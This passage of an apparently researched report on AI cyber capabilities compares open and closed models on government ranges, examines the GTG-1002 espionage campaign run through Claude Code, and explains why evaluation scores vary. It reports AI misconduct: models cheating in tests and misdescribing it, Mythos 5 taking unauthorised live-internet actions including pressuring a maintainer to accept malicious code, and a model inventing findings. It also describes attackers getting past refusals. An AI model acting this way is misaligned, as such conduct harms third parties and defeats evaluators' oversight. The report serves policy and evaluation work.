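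Open models did worse on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long task.

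AISI warned against extrapolating from these figures. The open models had caught up with closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, so a four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 did not mean that an open model would match Mythos Preview four months after its release.

The next large open model initially seemed to justify the warning. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two government institutes tested it in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

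| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws where the model ran its own code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, the company's test of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on that test. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed a few months later, but the best closed models were much more reliable.

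AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's next open-weight model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new network ranges with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, four to five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the lag between closed and open models had stayed about the same, while the capability available to everyone had increased.

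Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the "Doing Life" range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. No model AISI tested had finished that range by July. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models isn't meaningful, and they performed at a similar level on this test. Kimi also completed a harder version of the range once.

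Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. The model refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it.

Equal results on ranges don't establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The previous version, Kimi K3, could not turn a single ExploitBench flaw into running code. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Both of OpenAI's Astra models had completed it, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Mythos 5 represented the best closed models of June, but closed models had moved well beyond it by December.

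Estimates of the lag depend on the tests used. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks and puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI found a smaller average lag of about four months in general capability, which would mean open models are further behind in cyber than in other areas. But CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old model in cyber and a six-month-old one overall. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* also reports a longer lag in general capability than AISI found in cyber. These figures don't establish whether cyber skill spreads to open models faster or slower than other skills.

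The Decoder connects Kimi K3's weak results in exploit writing with allegations of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's classifiers may have kept exploits out of the answers that Moonshot could copy. This is speculative, but it would mean that access restrictions can slow imitators as well as attackers.

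### How much time restricted access buys

Restricting access to a model keeps its capabilities from the public only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI found that Mythos 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview at attacking small company networks, and Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model in November. Restricted access therefore kept the capability for that kind of attack from the public for about seven months.

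Defenders can't spend the whole period before open models catch up looking for flaws, because maintainers also need time to fix each flaw and users need time to install the fix. In a hypothetical case, open models catch up after five months. A partner finds a flaw at the end of the second month, the maintainers take two months to check and fix it, and users take up to two more to install the update. The slowest users are exposed for a month after attackers get an equally good model. If the partner had found the flaw in the first few weeks, every user would have had the fix in time. Restricted access is therefore most useful to defenders who start at once, and an organisation that waits months for approval may get little from it.

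Fixing vulnerabilities was already the slow part for Anthropic's partners in June. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, since people are finding and patching flaws, but expects the rise in disclosures to take a long time to level off. If so, a few months is little time to fix the flaws.

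The lag also understates how useful open models are to an unverified attacker, because testers measured the closed models with their system-level safeguards off. With those safeguards on, such an attacker may get more help from an open model that is six months behind than from the best closed one, so comparisons of models have to consider both capability and access.

Restrictions are still useful because they limit access to skills that open models lack, which in December included breaking into a network like Zero Energy. But restrictions on a particular model become less useful as open models catch up. For example, strict vetting for Mythos 5 did more to limit network attacks in June than after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

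### The case for open weights

Open weights give defenders independence. The export controls in June cut even approved security teams off from Mythos 5. Nobody can withdraw a model that a team already has on its own servers, and the supplier can't change or retire it. Defenders can also remove refusals that block their work, which matters to people who analyse malware or test exploits but don't qualify for a trusted access programme.

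Open models also offer privacy, because a hospital or bank investigating a break-in can run one without sending its logs to anyone. They can be cheaper too. AISI put the price of one long run on its ranges at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small organisation could scan its code far more often at the lowest of those prices, but attackers can use the cheaper models too.

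Researchers need the weights for work they can't do through a company's interface. Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, which provide some of the few public measurements of what cyber training adds to a model's abilities, depended on models that anyone may retrain. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues did not even use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to generate training examples, because of restrictions on that use. AISI says some of its safety research also requires access to weights.

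Those benefits don't all require the newest and strongest model. A researcher can learn a lot about how training affects cyber skill from a year-old model, and a hospital can use one to sort its logs privately. Defenders who need to prove that a new flaw is exploitable have a better claim to the strongest weights, but trusted access programmes try to serve these same people. A developer could sell hosted access first and publish the weights later, once maintainers have had time to use the model on important software. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot left about a month between hosted access and the release of the weights, which is enough time for outside testing but short for finding flaws and getting the fixes installed.

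Delaying a model's release does little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. This is the strongest reason for each developer to judge its release by marginal risk. But if every developer does this, a series of individually reasonable releases could produce the outcome that OpenAI's researchers warned about in 2025.

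## The GTG-1002 campaign: what attackers obtained from a public coding agent

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude Code, its public agent for writing and running software, to break into organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The case is evidence of what attackers can get from a public model in real attacks, where they can step in when the model gets stuck.

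### What the model did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly described at least 30 breaches, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* wrongly said the attack was ultimately prevented.

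The attackers chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. The attackers decided when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

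According to Anthropic, finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of the model's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting a database took two to six hours of the model's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. On these figures, people supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time.

Anthropic bases its claim of autonomy partly on the pace of the work. At the peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day. Nobody can type that fast, so software must have been driving the model. But an ordinary script can send requests that quickly, so the pace doesn't show how many of the important judgements came from the model.

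The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The parts played by skill, access and monitoring

The model's general skills made the campaign possible. Anthropic credits its ability to follow complex instructions, write software, and work in a loop with little supervision, along with its access to outside tools. Most of those tools were standard open-source programs that professional security testers also use, and the attackers' own software mainly connected these tools to the model. Security training may also have contributed, but the campaign relied more on ordinary coding and tool use than on rare exploit-writing skill.

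The model's skill was still limited, and every publicly evaluated model at the time scored zero on CyScenarioBench. GTG-1002 could succeed with it because people chose the targets, checked the results and could move on when an attack failed. A low score for a model working alone can therefore underestimate how much it helps a skilled team.

The attackers had access to Claude's skills through a commercial product open to the general public, five months before OpenAI launched its identity checks for riskier security work. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the attackers got past the refusals. Vetting users would have made the misuse harder, though perhaps not by much for a state-backed group.

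Monitoring ended the group's use of Claude after the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

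This response came too late to prevent the first intrusions. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran undetected. Closing an account doesn't remove an attacker from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its network access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

### Doubts about the evidence

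Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it included no indicators of compromise (traces, such as server addresses, that let defenders search their systems for the same attacker). He also said the attackers' techniques were standard and that existing security products could detect them. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" (rules that favour their own companies) were manipulating him.

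Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This answers part of Beaumont's objection, since some defenders could use the information, but it doesn't help the public check Anthropic's account. Anthropic's commercial and political interests are a good reason to want outside confirmation, though they don't make the account false.

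Klein also said that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and that people did this work. Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure covers tactical work during the attacks, so including the preparation would lower the model's share. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people, which is a large saving in labour even if the attack was far from fully automatic.

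Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done just as well. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques raises the same question. To answer it, Anthropic would need a comparison between the campaign's results and those of a similar team using conventional automation, which it has not published. Klein's figure of ten people is only his team's estimate.

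TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who didn't believe attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". The attackers could have done what Anthropic describes without any such ability. They had built software for the purpose and checked the model's work, and most of their attempts apparently failed.

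Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. She said a state group that wanted to stay hidden could have used its own model, so these attackers may have wanted attention. This is speculation, but if GTG-1002 cared less about secrecy than most spies do, Anthropic was more likely to catch it than a more careful group, so the case may not be typical.

### Reported misuse in 2026

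Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including criminals and lone activists. Software for directing groups of AI agents is now publicly available, so new attackers can skip much of the preparation that Klein called the hardest part. The table compares the 2025 campaign with three of the later cases.

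| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Organisations targeted | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 | Took email records from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Took student data from an education company and entered a retailer's live systems |
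| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Gained internal access to at least 14 |

The activist got into a third of the targets, apparently a higher success rate than GTG-1002's. But these were political parties, media, think-tanks and their software suppliers, which may be easier to break into than the government agencies and large technology companies that GTG-1002 targeted. The comparison is better evidence that one person can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations than that attacks have become more effective.

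Attacks have also become faster. Criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a case from Google's threat researchers in which a suspected criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours.

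The evidence on skill is mixed. Anthropic says that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the attackers mostly used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing. Yet GTG-10007 ran a continuous search for flaws that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, some of which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four of them. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* had announced that Google had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that the company believed AI had helped develop.

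*Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous zero-day pipeline against real targets. Anthropic's findings don't clearly contradict this. GTG-10007 used one automated process to search for flaws and another to try to exploit the same types of equipment, but people were involved in its intrusions. In Anthropic's other cases, people still chose targets and reviewed results. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises.

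In September, Google called the move towards AI agents incremental, but the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which introduces that edition, says "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". That page also promotes Google's AI security product, so the slogan is weaker evidence than the cases.

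OpenAI's autumn reports add less about intrusions. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, covers people who tried to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda.

### Which models attackers used

Anthropic's cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the Mythos models. Safeguards may be part of the reason, since Anthropic notes that they greatly reduce what those models will do for attackers. But Fable 5 had also been on general sale for only about two months of the period, and only vetted users could get Mythos. The cases show that attackers could do serious damage without Anthropic's strongest models.

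Some attackers stole their access. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. These keys are the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and gets past identity checks, because the activity looks like the customer's. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked.

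Mitchell reports that Google saw attackers use open-weight models as well as commercial ones for vulnerability research, exploit prototypes and malware development. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes a group, UNC6508, that targets American academic, medical and military research institutions in line with Chinese interests. The group ran an open-weight model on its victims' cloud systems. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* explains that this gave the group free computing power and let it avoid some of the monitoring done by commercial AI services.

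These cases don't show that attackers are abandoning commercial models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so they may be using open models alongside commercial ones. The evidence is also too early to show how attackers use the strongest open models. Google's September findings cover April to June and Anthropic's cases end in August, but Moonshot didn't publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November.

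### Why detected misuse is a biased sample

Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or on their own computers. Among Claude users, it is more likely to notice an attacker who sends thousands of requests than one who asks a few careful questions. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent large, noisy operations on commercial models compared with quiet or local ones.

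An invented example shows how this can distort a trend. Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models, where investigators detect 40% of them, and another 100 run open models on their own machines, where investigators detect 10%. Investigators find 50 attackers, 40 of them on hosted models, even though the two groups are the same size. If 50 attackers then switch from hosted to open models, investigators find only 35, a 30% drop, even though the total number of attackers hasn't changed.

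Better detection can make misuse appear to grow when it hasn't. If a developer improves its classifiers and bans twice as many accounts, misuse may have doubled, or the classifiers may be catching more of it. You can't tell which from the number of bans without an estimate of how many attackers the developer still misses.

Companies then choose which of the detected cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. In a larger study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concludes that high-risk attackers now stand out for how well they coordinate AI agents rather than for their technical skill. But GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) notes that these were only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment.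 Attackers who did more with Claude probably left more to assess, so the study may overstate how common complex operations are.

Investigations that start with a victim avoid some of these problems. Google draws partly on Mandiant, its incident-response business, which can find an intrusion whichever model the attacker used, including one run locally. But responders see only the break-ins that someone notices and asks them to investigate, and the traces left on a network may not show whether the attacker used AI.

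## Why one model can receive different cyber scores

Known attacks are a biased sample, so comparisons between models rest mostly on test scores. But the same model can get very different scores on the same test. GPT-5.5 solved about 13% of ExploitGym when Wang and colleagues ran the test and about 26% when OpenAI did. Scores also depend on the test conditions, so two scores are comparable only if those conditions match.

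### Token budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, because long runs cost money. A low limit can greatly understate a model's skill. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from early July 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens. Some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million.

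A low token limit mostly affects the longest tasks. AISI found that tasks taking a skilled person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A model may therefore finish every short task within the limit but run out of tokens on the long ones, which are closer to a real intrusion.

AISI also measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. For frontier models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because two months earlier the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours.

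In March, AISI and Irregular had found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which would be a little over five points per doubling. A government that saw only the 5% result could wrongly conclude that the model was far from dangerous.

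Attackers could easily afford the larger budget. In AISI's tests, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because testers have to repeat many tasks several times. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

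Even a budget of 50 million tokens may be too small to show the most a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached that budget. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average that fell short of full completion.

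Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a low limit both lowers scores and narrows the measured gap between newer and older models. The paper recommends giving all models the same budgets and reporting how their scores change as the budget grows.

### Model version

Developers often keep training a model after outside testers first get it, so one name can cover several saved versions, called checkpoints. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

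Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", the industrial range that the earlier one had failed to complete, so it was probably better.

The choice of checkpoint affects comparisons with other companies' models. In the same post, AISI reports a result of 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", which matches the first Mythos Preview checkpoint but is half the second's result. AISI had earlier reported 2 out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and did not explain the change.

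### Tools, prompts and number of tries

A model needs software, called a scaffold, to run its commands and return the results. The same model can do more with a better scaffold. ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, runs every model in the same standard scaffold. In that scaffold, Mythos Preview was the only one of the models first tested to run its own code. Cheng and colleagues report that one other model did this on 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Lee and Brumley's paper had put that count at 1. Both counts are small, but either means that at least one other model could write a complete exploit, an ability that did not show up in the standard scaffold.

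ExploitBench also has a version in which the scaffold nudges the model to keep going or finish. Including those runs raised Mythos Preview's total from 18 complete exploits to 21. The nudges may account for only part of that increase, because each version allowed three tries per flaw and the combined total reflects six. Opus 5's results give a cleaner comparison, and there nudging raised the average by only about half of one capability out of 16.

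The number of tries matters a lot when one success is enough. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try. A tester who reports the average would score it 20%. The chance of at least one success is 67% in five tries and 97% in 16, the number OpenAI allowed on its cyber ranges for GPT-5.3-Codex. The higher figures are relevant to an attacker who can fail unnoticed, such as when searching downloaded code. The 20% is more relevant to an attack on a monitored network, where one failure might alert the defenders.

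Repeated attempts help more when the model is told whether its last answer was right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured this on difficult academic questions. Letting models resubmit answers raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. AISI's cyber tests give this feedback, which is fairly realistic for exploit writing because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked.

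Outsiders can't always recreate a developer's test conditions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal test software, large budgets or configurations that customers can't get. It adds that similar practices are common across the industry. A customer who gets a lower score than the developer may therefore have tested the model correctly, but with weaker tools.

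### Safeguards and refusals

Testers who want to measure the most a model can do need to switch off its safeguards, or they will mistake blocked attempts for a lack of skill. AISI tests models with the developers' classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a July 2026 test, says these conditions don't reflect how the public accesses the models.

The effect can be enormous, as when Anthropic's default safeguards cut Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%.

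A model's score depends on how the test counts refusals. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 attack tasks with its safeguards off. The public version refuses 80 of the 100 tasks and solves 18 of the other 20, which are mostly easy. The public version scores 18% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they are excluded.

| Method of scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 60% |
| Safeguards on, blocked tasks count as failures | 18% |
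| Safeguards on, blocked tasks left out | 90% |

The 18% score is what an ordinary customer would get by simply asking, and the 60% score is the model's ceiling. The 90% score is a poor guide to either because it covers only the easiest fifth of the tasks. None of the three measures what a skilled attacker could get by working around the safeguards. That score would probably be between 18% and 60%, and testers can estimate it only by trying to defeat the safeguards.

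### Rule-breaking in tests

In cyber tests, models are supposed to hack only within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports that every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it in some cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat.

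The study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well.

Cheating can inflate a score because an automatic grader checks only whether the model submitted the right flag. If a model cheats in 14.1% of its runs, cheating can raise its success rate by at most 14.1 percentage points. The increase would be that large only if every attempt to cheat succeeded on a task the model would otherwise have failed. Cheating can also lower a score, since a failed shortcut takes tokens the model could have used on the real task.

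AISI used another language model to look for cheating. This monitor can miss cases, so the reported rates are lower bounds. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. For its published capability results, AISI also reviews transcripts by hand. AISI says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught.

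Other testers have also run into cheating. AISI says it significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol run by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

Testers must also decide whether an unintended solution counts. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is about tenfold if a success has to use the intended flaw, but only about sixfold if any flaw counts. The strict count better measures skill at exploiting a given flaw, while the looser count is closer to what matters to an attacker, who doesn't care which flaw works. Neither count should include answers that the model found in the test software, because a real target wouldn't contain them.

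A more serious case of rule-breaking led to the July incident report. AISI gave seven models internet access and ran a cyber challenge 122 times with them. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

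The incident also shows how test results can be unreliable. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent. In other runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, so a failure there is weak evidence that the model lacks skill.

### Who runs the test

Outside testers can check a developer's results only if they can use the model. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. It also reported that comparable US organisations had received access.

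Anthropic did not publicly explain why it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. In its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

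The UK government did not criticise the company. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

A possible reason emerged later in the month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model".

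The request may explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, but the public evidence is inconclusive. AISI did get early access to Astra, which is hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new model, unless the US had finished its own tests of Astra first. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had withdrawn the request. AISI later tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

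Outside reactions to the decision on Mythos 5.1 differed. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent safety tests mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more such cases and thought Britain shouldn't build its AI strategy around AISI.

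Anthropic published cyber scores for Mythos 5.1, but at launch there was no AISI result to compare with AISI's result for Mythos 5. A missing result leaves readers more dependent on the developer's choice of tests, tools and budgets, but it isn't evidence that the model is weak or that the developer has exaggerated.

### Doubling times and release dates

AISI has repeatedly raised its estimate of how fast models are improving at cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that their time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

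These estimates use a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI chose to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The test was too easy to measure the newest models' horizons precisely. Only six of its tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

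The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

A larger token budget raises models' scores and also makes progress look faster. AISI found that the trend for models released in the year before the July briefing was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Two forecasters could study the same models and disagree about the pace of progress only because they used different token limits.

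A newer model will usually beat an older one whatever its developer decided about cyber training. Opus 5 came out five months after Opus 4.6, so at a doubling time of 4.7 months, ordinary progress alone would let it handle tasks about twice as long. Comparing Opus 5 with models released at about the same time is a better way to judge the effect of leaving out cyber training.

AISI also used release dates to estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Part of that estimate came from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Newer models tend to gain more from larger token budgets, so the estimated lag might be different with a limit of 50 million.

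The lag also depends on which release date one uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed Mythos 5 by about four months as a hosted model and about five as an open-weight one. The later date applies to an attacker who wants to run the model privately, because nobody outside Moonshot could do that until the company published the weights.

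## How to weigh training and access when comparing models

Even when testers give two models the same tasks, tools and budget, a difference in scores doesn't show whether training or access caused it. To find out, testers have to hold either training or access fixed while changing the other. The table lists what stayed fixed and what changed in each of the seven cases.

| Case | Training | Access | What stayed the same | What one can conclude |
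|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Many undisclosed changes | Selected partners for Mythos Preview, general sale for Opus 4.6 | Tasks and tester, in most tests | Exploit skill rose sharply, but the cause is unsettled |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Attempt to reduce cyber skills (Opus 4.7), no deliberate cyber training (Opus 5), many other changes | General sale, with stricter blocks on Opus 5 | Safeguards off in the capability tests | Leaving out cyber training didn't keep skill low, but may have held back exploit writing |
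| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No difference | Cyber blocks on Fable 5, none for Mythos 5 partners | The weights | Access explains the whole difference in what users get |
| OpenAI's three levels of GPT-5.5 | Extra training for GPT-5.5-Cyber only | More permissions at each level | The model, for the two lower levels | Access explains the gap between the lower levels; for GPT-5.5-Cyber the two effects are mixed |
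| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed changes since GPT-5.6 Sol | Default or Daybreak Blue | The model, across both levels | Approval raises completion of exploit requests from 2.4% to 92%; the cause of Astra's greater skill is unknown |
| Open-weight models | Security training for small Qwen3 models | Anyone can download them | The starting model and the test | Security training raised the scores of small models; its effect on the largest is unknown |
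| The GTG-1002 campaign | No comparison | A public product with trained refusals and monitoring | No comparison | A public agent did much of the work in real intrusions, but how much it added is unknown |

The clearest evidence about access comes from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic gave two groups of users the same weights. For training, it comes from the Qwen3 experiments, in which researchers tested each model before and after security training. But the largest of those models had 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model from July, has 2.8 trillion, according to Irregular.

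The good evidence covers leading models for access but much smaller models for training. A tester can check a developer's claim about a block by switching the block on and off, but checking a claim about training would mean training the model again.

### A procedure for comparing models

A single ranking of models by their usefulness to attackers would mislead, because attackers don't all have access to the same versions. It works better to go through five steps:

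1. Name the attacker.
2. List the configurations that attacker can reach, and on what date.
3. Compare finding flaws, writing exploits and carrying out full attacks separately, using matched tests.
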